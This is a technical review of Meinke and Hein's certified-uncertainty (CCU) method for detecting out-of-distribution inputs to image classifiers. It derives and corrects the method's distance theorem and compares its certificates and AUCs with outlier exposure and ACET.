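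Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) give the best-known evidence in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers of SVHN averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, this difference makes the density of a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher than that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher density to handwritten digits. VAEs and PixelCNNs, which predict an image pixel by pixel, showed the same pattern, and averaging five flows made almost no difference. The study left out GANs because evaluating their likelihood is an open problem.

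Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house-number images in SVHN vary less around them. When a log-density curves downwards around its peak, data with the same mean and a smaller spread has a higher average log-density. For a restricted version of Glow, they showed that an approximation based on this curvature predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the trained parameters. They also raised the likelihood of both datasets by making the images greyer.

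Gaussians also have this problem, because their log-density curves downwards everywhere. In an idealised case of CCU, images have 3,072 pixel values and each mixture has a single component. Both components have the same centre, but the in-component has width σ and the out-component 2σ. The ratio of in-density to out-density is 2³⁰⁷² (about 10⁹²⁵) at the centre and falls to 1 at a distance of about 75σ. Typical samples lie about 55σ from the centre for the in-component and about 111σ for the out-component, so the mixtures would separate the two correctly. But a foreign image only 20σ from the centre would have a higher density ratio than a typical in-component sample, and only the network could lower the confidence on it.

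*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) argues that for any density model that is finite on the training set, there is another with exactly the same values on the training images and high values on any chosen set of foreign images. Both have the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood can't distinguish between them, and the outcome depends on which functions the architecture favours. A Gaussian mixture restricts the choice in advance, because its density must eventually fall off as exp(−distance²) whatever happens in training.

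The mixtures, however, do little to help distinguish one kind of photograph from another. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on separating its images from those in CIFAR-100, CCU reached an AUC of 0.942, slightly below the 0.953 of plain outlier exposure. One goal Meinke and Hein named for future work was stronger generative models whose behaviour far from the data can be controlled.

### Flows with controlled tails

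Later research on normalizing flows provides much of what such a model would need. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proves that a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, can't turn light-tailed noise into a heavy-tailed distribution. Light tails fall off at least exponentially, as a Gaussian's do, and heavy tails fall off more slowly. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) adds that many flows are Lipschitz, either by design or because of their architecture and activation functions.

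If neither a flow nor its inverse stretches distances by more than a factor L, and the noise is a standard Gaussian, the change-of-variables formula for densities gives

p_in(x) ≤ (L/√(2π))^d · exp( −‖x − x₀‖² / (2L²) ),

where x₀ is the image that the flow produces from zero noise. The right-hand side has the tail of a Gaussian of width L. Pairing the flow with an out-distribution that includes a Gaussian component wider than L would therefore make the density ratio vanish far from the data, and CCU's limit would carry over. The finite distance is the difficulty. For L = 2, d = 3,072 and one out-component of width 2L centred at x₀, the bound on the ratio falls to 1 only at a distance of 261, far beyond the maximum of 55.4 between two images.

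A heavy-tailed out-distribution would remove the need to compare widths, since its density would exceed that of any light-tailed model far enough from the data. Laszkiewicz, Lederer and Fischer (2022), in *Marginal Tail-Adaptive Normalizing Flows*, prove that one can control the tails of each coordinate of an autoregressive flow through the noise distribution. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) keeps the noise Gaussian and adds a transformation that produces heavy tails with adjustable weight. The in-distribution still needs light tails, which can be hard to ensure if a single feature has extreme values. According to a theorem in *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025), when a flow mixes coordinates with different tails, the heaviest tail dominates.

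These methods aim to model extreme values accurately, for example in weather and climate data, rather than to bound a classifier's confidence. Flows on heavy-tailed data are also still poorly understood, according to *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026), which gives a proof that flows can learn such distributions under mild assumptions. Work on classifiers has mostly used other approaches. *Density-Softmax* (2023) fits a flow to a network's learned features instead of to images, and CCU's successor, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), obtains its limit on confidence without a density model.

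### Choosing the out-distribution

CCU assumes that one can specify a distribution for everything outside the task, although "everything else" has no natural frequencies. Any set of out-components that obeys the width rule produces the limit far from the data, even if their centres are meaningless. But the choice of distribution matters a great deal at the distances where real images lie.

One option is uniform noise, the least informative distribution on the image cube. Its density is 1 inside the cube and 0 outside, so using it alone would remove the guarantee for inputs outside the cube, where w(x) would be 1. For unbounded inputs, Meinke and Hein suggest a Gaussian, the least informative distribution with a given variance.

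Uniform noise is also a poor substitute for unfamiliar pictures. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that ranking inputs by their true in-distribution density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates task images from uniform noise. This is because with p_out = 1 the weight becomes p_in/(p_in + λ), which increases with p_in. A classifier can tell photographs of cats and lorries from noise without learning what distinguishes them from other photographs. In their experiments, a network trained to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise did so perfectly, but its mean AUC on seven other datasets was 0.459, slightly worse than guessing.

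Meinke and Hein instead used 80 Million Tiny Images as a proxy for all possible images. Its creators have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images. Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced it with OpenImages, a collection of about 9 million photographs, and compared several outlier sets. The table gives results for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the share of foreign images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of genuine ones, so lower is better. The networks in the first and third rows were also trained with stronger image augmentation.

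| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-100 | Faces (CelebA) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 60.6% | 76.5% | 0.03% |
| OpenImages | 54.1% | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 26.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Training on house numbers taught the network to reject house numbers but did not help it reject the other two datasets. Tiny Images worked far better than OpenImages as the outlier set for CIFAR-100, which Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute to the CIFAR images being a subset of Tiny Images. Part of its success therefore depended on an unusually close match between the outliers and the task. They also found that trivial differences can spoil an outlier set. For example, if the outliers were resized with a different method from the task images, a network can learn to detect only the resizing.

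The prior ratio λ is a further assumption. Setting it to 1 means expecting as many foreign inputs as genuine ones. If only one input in 101 is foreign, λ is 0.01, and the confidence at a density ratio of 1 can then reach 99.1% instead of 55%. Meinke and Hein say that λ should in principle reflect how harmful overconfident predictions are, but they use 1. For images, λ may have little direct effect on the prediction. In the idealised case of two components with widths σ and 2σ, the density ratio falls from 100 to 0.01 over a distance of 0.16σ, and multiplying λ by a million moves the point where w = 1/2 by about 0.24σ.

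λ also sets how much the outliers count in training, and here it can matter more. When Bitterwolf and colleagues varied it between 0.1 and 2 for outlier exposure, the mean share of accepted foreign images stayed between 14% and 16% on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the task it was 52% at λ = 0.1, 35% at λ = 1 and 33% at λ = 2.

Their most important result for CCU concerns the formula itself. They prove that a classifier that minimises the expected outlier exposure loss perfectly has the predictions

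P(in | x) · P(k | x, in) + (1 − P(in | x)) / K,

which is CCU's weighted average with the true probabilities in place of estimates. At any given x, the loss asks the classifier to match the true class probabilities with weight P(in | x) and the uniform distribution with weight 1 − P(in | x), and the best single answer is the average of the two. An ideal outlier exposure network would thus already behave like CCU wherever the two distributions supply training data. A real ReLU network has to approximate the average with affine pieces, and far from the data those pieces run off towards certainty. CCU writes the average into the architecture and computes its weight from densities with known tails, which is where its guarantee comes from.

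Both methods have the same ideal predictions, so they also share a limitation, which Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate with coins. Suppose a classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the correct prediction for a photograph of that side is 1/K for each of the K countries. A poker chip, as an outlier, also gets 1/K for each. Confidence alone therefore can't distinguish a coin showing its common side from an object that isn't a coin, but the weight w(x) can if the densities are accurate.

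## The distance at which the guarantee begins

CCU's limit doesn't show how far away an input must be, so Meinke and Hein also calculate a distance beyond which confidence must be low. Their Theorem 3.1 gives this distance in terms of the centres, widths and heights of the two Gaussian mixtures, without using anything from the network itself. The formula below corrects one term that is too small by a factor of √2 in the paper.

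### The theorem

Choose a tolerance ε > 0, and suppose that every out-component is wider than every in-component. The theorem gives a condition under which no class gets a probability above (1 + ε)/K at an input z. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, that ceiling is 11%. The condition is

D(z) ≥ s + c·(2/Δ + 1/√Δ) + θ·√(2/Δ)·√(log L),

where D(z) is again the distance from z to the nearest training input. The other symbols are as follows.

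| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ, σ | centre and width of the in-component closest to z, when the distance to each component is divided by that component's width |
| ν, θ, β | centre, width and height of one out-component |
| s | distance from μ to the training input nearest to z |
| c | distance from μ to ν |
| Δ | θ²/σ² − 1, which is positive because θ is larger than σ |
| A | sum of the heights of all the in-components |
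| L | (K − 1)·A / (ε·λ·β), where λ is the prior ratio |

The term s accounts for training inputs that lie away from the centre of the component, and the term with c accounts for the two components having different centres. The out-component starts lower than the in-component but decays more slowly, and the remaining term, θ·√(2/Δ)·√(log L), is the distance at which it exceeds the in-component by the required margin.

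Meinke and Hein use the out-component with the smallest value at z. But the proof works for any out-component, so one can pick whichever gives the shortest distance.

The right-hand side varies from input to input because μ, σ and s depend on z, but a modest computation gives a single distance threshold that is valid for every z. For each of the 100 in-components, the computation sets s to the distance from the component's centre to the farthest training input, then picks the out-component that makes the right-hand side smallest. The threshold is the largest of the 100 resulting values. With 50,000 training images, this takes 5 million distances between centres and images and 10,000 between centres.

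The theorem allows any distance function that obeys the triangle inequality, including the rescaled one that Meinke and Hein use for images.

### The proof

The proof starts from the bound on CCU's confidence in terms of the density ratio r(z), which one can rewrite as

conf(z) ≤ (1/K)·[1 + (K − 1)·r(z)/(r(z) + λ)] ≤ (1/K)·[1 + (K − 1)·r(z)/λ].

The second inequality holds because removing r(z) from the denominator can only make the fraction larger. Confidence therefore stays at or below (1 + ε)/K whenever r(z) ≤ ελ/(K − 1). For ten classes, ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, this condition requires the in-distribution density to be at most one ninetieth of the out-distribution density.

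Next, a single pair of components replaces the two mixtures. Write u for the distance from z to μ. Of all the in-components, the one centred at μ has the largest exponential factor at z, because z is closest to it in multiples of its width. Using that factor for every in-component gives p_in(z) ≤ A·exp(−u²/(2σ²)). The out-distribution density is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. Dividing the first bound by the second gives

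r(z) ≤ (A/β)·exp( −u²/(2σ²) + dist(z, ν)²/(2θ²) ).

The distance from z to ν still has to go. By the triangle inequality it is at most u + c, so r(z) is small enough whenever

u²/(2σ²) − (u + c)²/(2θ²) ≥ log L.

Multiplying by 2θ² and replacing θ²/σ² with 1 + Δ turns this into a quadratic inequality in u:

Δ·u² − 2c·u − c² − 2θ²·log L ≥ 0.

The parabola opens upwards, so the inequality holds for every u at or beyond the larger root:

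u ≥ c/Δ + √( c²/Δ² + c²/Δ + 2θ²·log L/Δ ).

The square root of a sum is never more than the sum of the square roots. Splitting the root into its three parts therefore gives a slightly stronger condition that is easier to read:

u ≥ c·(2/Δ + 1/√Δ) + θ·√(2/Δ)·√(log L).

This step requires log L to be non-negative. That almost always holds for Meinke and Hein's mixtures, because A/β is at least 100·2^d for d-dimensional inputs.

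The last step is to replace u, the distance to a centre, with D(z), the distance to the training data. Applying the triangle inequality again gives D(z) ≤ u + s. So if D(z) is at least s plus the right-hand side above, then u is at least that right-hand side, which completes the proof.

### The missing factor of √2

Meinke and Hein print the last term as (θ/√Δ)·√(log L). But the quadratic contains 2θ²·log L, and taking the square root leaves a factor of √2 that their formula lacks. (The main text also misprints the argument of the logarithm. One version turns the fraction upside down and another omits λ, while the appendix gives it correctly.)

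An example with a one-dimensional input and two classes shows that the factor matters. The only training point is at 0, the in-component has width 1, and the out-component has width 2. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a confidence of at most 55%. These choices give s = c = 0, Δ = 3, A/β = 2 and L = 20. The printed formula then gives a threshold of 2.00, and the corrected one gives 2.83.

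The density ratio at x is 2·exp(−3x²/8). At x = 2 it is 0.45, so confidence can reach 65%. Even the simple classifier with scores x and −x nearly reaches this limit, because its confidence at x = 2 is 98% and CCU's average lowers that only to 64.9%. At x = 2.83 the ratio is 0.1 and confidence is at most 54.5%, as guaranteed.

The error is visible here because the training point and both centres coincide, so the triangle inequality holds with equality. In other arrangements the error can be hidden. With the training point at 1 and the out-component centred at −1, the printed formula gives a threshold of 4.24, while the corrected formula gives 5.07. The density ratio is at most 0.1 at every input more than about 3.57 from the training point, so the printed threshold happens to hold.

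The error can also be much larger than a confidence of 65% instead of 55%. When all the centres coincide with the nearest training input, the ratio at the printed distance is the geometric mean of its value at the centre and its intended value. In one dimension, these values are 2 and 0.1, so the ratio is √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45. For a colour image with 3,072 values and a ten-class task, the ratio is 2³⁰⁷² at the centre and about 10⁴⁶¹ at the printed distance. The network could therefore be completely certain at that distance.

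No published correction seems to exist. Meinke and Hein last revised the preprint in February 2020. The successor paper, *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), describes CCU's guarantee as confidence that decreases away from the training data, without repeating the distance formula.

The correction does not change the limit, because the distance stays finite when one of its terms grows by a factor of √2. It also does not affect the certified results in Meinke and Hein's experiments, which come from CCU's ball certificates. These bound the density ratio over a ball directly, without solving the quadratic.

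### Two dimensions and three thousand

How far out the threshold lies depends heavily on the number of input values, d. The effect is easiest to see with one component in each mixture and a shared centre, since the confidence bound then depends only on the distance u from that centre. Take widths of 1 and 2, ten classes, λ = 1 and a target of 11%. The density ratio has to fall to 0.0112, and for general widths it reaches a required value r₀ when

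u² = 2σ²·[ d·log(θ/σ) + log(1/r₀) ] / (1 − σ²/θ²).

This distance means little unless we know where the training data lie. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) explains that a Gaussian of width σ in d dimensions, when d is large, has most of its probability near the radius σ√d. Its density is highest at the centre, but there is so much more volume near that radius that it outweighs the lower density. The table uses σ√d as the typical radius of the data.

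| Input values (d) | Typical radius | Bound falls to 55% | Bound falls to 11% | 11% distance ÷ typical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.92 | 3.96 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 13.60 | 14.03 | 1.40 |
| 784 | 28.0 | 38.07 | 38.22 | 1.37 |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | 75.35 | 75.43 | 1.36 |

The third and fourth rows are for inputs with as many values as an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, respectively. All distances are in multiples of the in-component's width. The value 55.4 is also, by coincidence, the greatest Euclidean distance between two images in the pixel cube (both numbers are √3072), but the two distances are not comparable.

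Both components contain a total probability of 1, but the out-component is twice as wide in every direction, so its height at the centre is lower by a factor of 2^d. The threshold is the distance at which its slower decay has made up that deficit. The logarithm of the deficit and the square of the typical radius both grow in proportion to d, so the factor in the last column approaches √((8/3)·log 2), or 1.36. The tolerance adds a fixed log(1/r₀) = 4.5 to the logarithm of the deficit, which is most of the total with two input values but small beside the 2,129 it is added to with 3,072.

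For the same reason, making the guarantee stricter in high dimensions barely increases the distance at which it begins. Lowering the confidence target for a photograph from 11% to 10.01% moves the threshold outwards by only 0.08.

The fall in confidence is also abrupt. The bound is still 99% at a distance of 75.27, but it drops to 55% at 75.35 and 11% at 75.43. In this idealised case, CCU effectively returns the network's own output inside a sphere of radius 75.3 and a uniform prediction outside it. The fall is more gradual in two dimensions, where the bound is 82% at the centre and reaches 11% at a distance of 3.96.

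Almost no data lie near the switch. *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on computing Bayesian evidence, gives the spread of a Gaussian's radius as about 0.71 widths in any dimension. The switch, at 75.4, is therefore about 28 standard deviations from 55.4. Samples from the out-component lie near 110.9, with a spread of 1.41, so the switch is 25 of their standard deviations closer to the centre. The mixtures would separate their own samples equally well with the switch anywhere in a wide range.

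An image at a distance of 65 lies in the gap, more than 13 standard deviations outside the shell of familiar data. Yet the out-component assigns the image an even lower density than the in-component does. The density ratio is therefore about 10²³⁷, and the bound allows the network full confidence.

A detector could instead test whether an input lies in the shell that contains most of the probability, called the typical set. *SCOPED* (2025), a detection method for diffusion models, starts from this idea and explains that a point with high density can still be atypical. For one Gaussian, the test compares u²/σ² with d. At a distance of 65 widths, u²/σ² is 4,225 and d is 3,072, whereas for ordinary samples u²/σ² differs from d by around 78. The test would easily reject the image, and it would also reject an image only 20 widths from the centre. CCU makes no such comparison, and for an input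 in the gap it depends on the network having learned to be uncertain.

### The width of the out-component

Moving the two widths closer together would appear to bring the threshold nearer to the data. The table varies the out-width and keeps d at 3,072, the in-width at 1 and the target at 11%. The last column gives the distance from μ with the centre of the out-component moved 20 units away, measured in the least favourable direction, straight away from the out-component.

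| Out-width | Threshold, shared centre | Multiple of typical radius | Threshold, centres 20 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 58.5 | 1.06 | 215.2 |
| 2 | 75.4 | 1.36 | 83.3 |
| 10 | 119.6 | 2.16 | 119.8 |

With a shared centre, an out-width of 1.1 looks like an excellent choice, since low confidence begins only 3 units beyond the typical training image. The threshold is then close to its minimum of 57.6, which occurs at an out-width of about 1.04. Below that width, the threshold rises again because the tolerance term is divided by an ever smaller difference in width.

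Trained mixtures have 100 components each, and their centres need not coincide. When z lies u units beyond the in-component's centre, on the line leading directly away from an out-component, the logarithm of the density ratio contains a term −u²·(1/σ² − 1/θ²)/2, which lowers it, and a term c·u/θ², which raises it. For an out-width θ of 1.1 and a separation c of 20, these terms are −0.087u² and 16.5u. The squared term does not cancel the linear one until u is about 190, and only beyond that point can it begin to offset the difference in height.

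At an out-width of 2, the same separation adds only 8 units to the threshold. At 10 it adds almost nothing, but the out-component is then so low at the centre that, even with its slower decay, it needs a greater distance to catch up with the in-component. The factor of two that Meinke and Hein enforce between the widths is therefore a reasonable compromise, although the theorem gives no reason to prefer exactly two. That factor is only a minimum, and if training makes an out-component much wider, the threshold calculated from it moves outwards slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of log(θ/σ).

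### How much the triangle inequality gives away

The distances in both tables are measured from the centre of a component, while the theorem uses the distance from the nearest training input. Converting from the first to the second makes the theorem's threshold much larger than it needs to be. Suppose again that the components have widths 1 and 2 and share a centre at the mean of the training images, and that every training image lies 55.4 from that centre. The theorem then requires D(z) to be at least 55.4 + 75.4 = 130.9.

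Adding s in full protects against the case where the centre lies exactly between z and its nearest training image. That cannot happen here. Because the centre is the mean of the training images, they can't all lie on the far side of it from z. Seen from the centre, at least one of them is within 90 degrees of z, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

D(z)² ≤ u² + 55.4².

Any input with D(z) of at least 93.6 therefore has u of at least 75.4, which is enough for the proof, so the threshold drops from 130.9 to 93.6. The printed formula would give 108.8, which is sufficient despite the missing factor, again because the bound is loose. Meinke and Hein couldn't use this argument in their theorem because it requires right angles, which a general distance function lacks. Their rescaled distance for images does have them, so the improvement is available for CCU as they built it whenever the centre is suitably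 placed.

Even 93.6 is a worst case over all directions. Low confidence begins only 20 units beyond a training image along the line from the centre through that image.

The slack is large enough to exclude the inputs the theorem seems designed for. A typical sample from the out-component lies 110.9 from the centre. Because independent directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, the sample is about 123.9 from a typical training image and somewhat less from the nearest. Both distances are below 130.9, so the theorem gives no bound, even though the density ratio at such a sample is around 10⁻¹⁰⁷⁶ and CCU's prediction there is uniform to more than a thousand decimal places.

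The bound is looser still when the components have different centres. With the out-component 20 units away and twice as wide, the exact root of the quadratic is 83.3, but splitting the square root into three parts raises it to 100.3. Even 83.3 is calculated for a z directly opposite the out-component. If z lies perpendicular to the line between the centres, as most directions nearly are, low confidence begins at 76.3. The proof also keeps only one of the out-components, but this has little effect by comparison. With 100 components of equal width in each mixture, discarding 99 of the out-components moves the threshold by 0.08.

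*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* (2023), Meinke's doctoral thesis, describes a method, evidently CCU, that ensures low confidence on data "very far away". Meinke and colleagues write that CCU gives no guarantee for inputs close to the in-distribution, which they attribute to Gaussian mixtures being too weak a model for complex images. The idealised example adds another reason, which would apply even if the data were Gaussian. The ratio of two well-fitted densities is still enormous for a long way beyond the data.

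Evaluating the two mixtures at a particular input and putting their density ratio into the confidence bound avoids all these losses. The theorem is needed only for statements about inputs that are not available to evaluate.

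## Which images the certificates cover

Evaluating CCU's two mixtures at an image bounds the confidence on that image alone. The bound no longer applies if an attacker alters the image slightly to get a confident wrong answer. Meinke and Hein therefore extend the calculation to every image within a chosen distance of the original, which produces a ball certificate.

### From one image to a ball

Let x₀ be the given image and R the radius of the ball. By the triangle inequality, moving from x₀ to another point of the ball changes the distance to any centre by at most R. So the in-distribution density is nowhere higher than it would be if every in-component were R closer to x₀ (or at distance zero, if its centre lies inside the ball). The out-distribution density is nowhere lower than it would be if every out-component were R farther away. Dividing one by the other bounds the density ratio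 throughout the ball:

b(R) = [ Σ_k α_k · exp(−max{dist(x₀, μ_k) − R, 0}² / (2σ_k²)) ] / [ Σ_l β_l · exp(−(dist(x₀, ν_l) + R)² / (2θ_l²)) ]

Corollary 3.1 of the CCU paper puts b(R) where the density ratio stood in the bound on confidence:

conf(x) ≤ (b(R) + λ/K) / (b(R) + λ) for every x within distance R of x₀.

Like the bound for a single image, this holds whatever the network's scores are.

The corollary gives a bound for a ball of known radius, but it is usually more useful to find the largest radius R that keeps the bound within a chosen value. Meinke and Hein choose 1.1/K, which is 11% for ten classes and 1.1% for a hundred. With λ = 1, b(R) must then be at most 0.1/(K − 1.1), or about 0.011 for ten classes and 0.001 for a hundred. No simple formula gives R, but b(R) always increases with R, so bisection finds it. The search starts with R = 0, where b is small enough, and a radius where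 b is too large, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the crossing. Twenty rounds narrow the interval by a factor of about a million. The method fails only if b is already too large at R = 0, and Meinke and Hein found no uniform-noise image where this happened.

The result is conservative for the idealised pair of Gaussians, which have widths 1 and 2 and a shared centre, over 3,072 input values. A typical sample from the out-component lies 110.9 from the centre, and the 11% bound holds everywhere beyond 75.4. The largest valid ball around the sample therefore has a radius of about 35.4, but bisection on b(R) gives 18.8. The radius is smaller because the formula combines the smallest possible distance to the in-component with the largest possible distance to the out-component, and these occur at opposite ends of the ball when the centres coincide. With one component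 in each mixture, the bound on the ratio is exact when x₀ lies on the line between the two centres, because moving towards one then means moving away from the other. Even so, 18.8 improves on the distance theorem, which gives no bound for this sample.

### The search inside the balls

Meinke and Hein tested the certificates on images of uniform noise, which clearly belong to no class. For each of five datasets, they drew 200 noise images and used bisection to find the largest ball around each image in which the certificate limits confidence to 1.1/K. They then used gradient steps to search each ball for the image on which a classifier was most confident. Each search used 500 steps and 50 random starting points, and kept pixel values between 0 and 1.

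A search succeeded if it found an image on which the classifier's confidence was higher than its median confidence on genuine test images. The table gives the percentage of balls in which the search succeeded. The "GAN outliers" method trains the classifier to be uncertain on generated images close to the task's own. For Monte Carlo dropout, the search used the variance of the predictions instead of confidence.

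| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST (clothing) | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.0 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| GAN outliers | 43.5 | 99.0 | 0 | 100 | 89.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ACET | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
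| CCU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for CCU follow from the proof, since no image in the balls can receive confidence above 1.1/K. Outlier exposure separates unaltered uniform noise from house numbers with an AUC of 1.000, but its AUC on the same task fell to 0.000 after the search, so testing only on random noise would have missed this failure.

The comparison favours CCU in one respect, because its own mixtures determined where to search. The balls are large, and the search sometimes found images far from the original noise. If the balls had contained genuine photographs, high confidence inside them would have been correct. Meinke and Hein found no training or test images in any of the balls. For CIFAR-10, finding none among 10,000 test images implies, at 95% confidence, that the balls contain less than about 0.03% of the in-distribution probability mass.

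ACET did almost as well without a proof, but its success depended on the training images. The version in the table trained on altered photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. When Meinke and Hein instead trained it on uniform noise, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the search succeeded in 95.5% of the balls for SVHN, 64.5% for CIFAR-10 and 96.5% for CIFAR-100, even though the test also starts from noise. They attribute this to the training changes and the test balls having very different shapes and little overlap. Low confidence under one kind of change evidently need not carry over to another, even around similar images.

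### What the certificates cost

Meinke and Hein say that CCU does not reduce test accuracy. Their error rates support this for four of the datasets, but on CIFAR-100 CCU's error rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. The last column of the table shows how many genuine test images received a confidence below 1.1/K, the ceiling used for noise.

| Dataset | Error, ordinary network | Error, outlier exposure | Error, ACET | Error, CCU | Genuine images below 1.1/K in CCU |
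|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 0% |
| SVHN | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 4.7% | 6.1% | 5.8% | 5.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 24.7% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 1.30% |

On CIFAR-10, 529 of the 10,000 test images received confidence below 11%. A system that rejected every input below that threshold would be certain to reject all the noise in the certified balls, but it would also reject about one in nineteen test images. The low confidence on those images could come from the density weight or the network's uncertainty, and the published figures don't separate the two.

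These images also limit what the certificates can prove about detection. If the most confident image in every ball reached the 11% bound, the AUC for CIFAR-10 would be 0.947, because the 5.29% of genuine images below the bound would rank beneath the noise. The corresponding figures are 0.987 for CIFAR-100 and 0.999 for SVHN. In the actual search, CCU's AUC was 1.000 on every dataset, so the highest confidence found in any CIFAR-10 ball was below 10.01%, the lowest confidence on any genuine image. The 11% bound is loose in practice, as the example with two Gaussians suggests.

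### Ordinary foreign images

Uniform noise is convenient for testing, but a deployed classifier is more likely to receive a photograph of something outside its task. The next table gives Meinke and Hein's AUCs for unaltered images.

| Task | Foreign images | Ordinary network | Outlier exposure | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.953 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
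| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.919 | 0.986 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred noise | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 0.968 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.788 | 0.935 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 0.810 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred noise | 0.734 | 0.869 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 0.933 | 0.991 | 1.000 |

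CCU clearly improves on the ordinary network, but so does outlier exposure, which has no density model. On photographs, CCU and outlier exposure score within about 0.015 of each other, with outlier exposure usually ahead. CCU's mixtures seem to help only on noise. For handwritten letters shown to a digit classifier, CCU scored 0.920 and outlier exposure scored 0.958.

CCU did slightly better in an independent comparison by Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) in *ATOM*, which averaged results over six foreign datasets of house numbers, textures and scenes. With CIFAR-10 as the task, CCU and outlier exposure were practically equal, at 0.989 and 0.988. With CIFAR-100, CCU led by 0.910 to 0.881. But Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so it is hard to tell how much of that lead came from the density model rather than chance. Training CCU took about 6.7 hours, compared with 5 for outlier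 exposure and 17 for ACET.

Chen and colleagues also altered the foreign images. In one test they made 75 corrupted versions of each image, using 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and kept the version that the detector scored as most familiar. CCU's AUC fell to 0.894 on CIFAR-10 and 0.483 on CIFAR-100, again close to outlier exposure (0.907 and 0.450). In another test they searched for small pixel changes that raised confidence. On CIFAR-10, AUC then fell to 0.0035 for CCU and 0.0034 for outlier exposure. With or without the mixtures, an altered foreign image got higher confidence than a genuine CIFAR-10 image in more than 99% of pairs.

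### Certificates for small pixel changes

Bitterwolf and colleagues, in the paper with the certified chimpanzee, examined what CCU could guarantee against such changes. They retrained CCU from the public code, using their own network design and stronger image augmentation. The retrained network classified 91.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, more than any other network in their comparison, and its mean confidence on those images was 89.4%.

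They then allowed each pixel value of a foreign image to change by at most 0.01, which is hardly visible, and calculated two more AUCs. The adversarial AUC uses the highest confidence that an attack finds near each foreign image. The attack ran for 500 steps from five starting points and also tried altered images that had fooled other networks. The guaranteed AUC uses a proven upper bound on the confidence near each image, so no attack within this limit can push the AUC below it.

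| Foreign images | CCU's mean confidence, unaltered | CCU's AUC, unaltered | CCU's adversarial AUC | Outlier exposure's adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32.5% | 0.930 | 0.233 | 0.110 |
| SVHN | 20.5% | 0.971 | 0.148 | 0.037 |
| Classrooms | 12.6% | 0.993 | 0.382 | 0.200 |
| Uniform noise | 10.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.757 |

CCU's guaranteed AUC was zero in every row. The upper bound on its confidence averaged 100.0% for all four kinds of foreign image, which guarantees nothing because no classifier's confidence can exceed 100%. This was true even for uniform noise, on which CCU's actual confidence was the lowest possible.

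For uniform noise, Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the changes they allowed and those that CCU certifies. CCU uses a rescaled distance, so its certified balls are ellipsoids in pixel space. To cover every change of up to 0.01 per pixel, they had to use an ellipsoid so large that it also contains images for which the bound is useless. The attack results support their explanation, since CCU's AUC on uniform noise stayed at 1.000 under attack even when they tripled the permitted change to 0.03. CCU probably does have low confidence around uniform noise, but its certificates have the wrong shape to prove it for this kind of change.

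The same defence doesn't work for photographs, because the attack found actual images with high confidence. An adversarial AUC of 0.233 means that an altered CIFAR-100 image outscored a genuine CIFAR-10 image about three times out of four. No valid certificate of low confidence, of any shape, could cover those altered images. Tripling the permitted change reduced the adversarial AUC to 0.016 for CIFAR-100 and 0.004 for classrooms.

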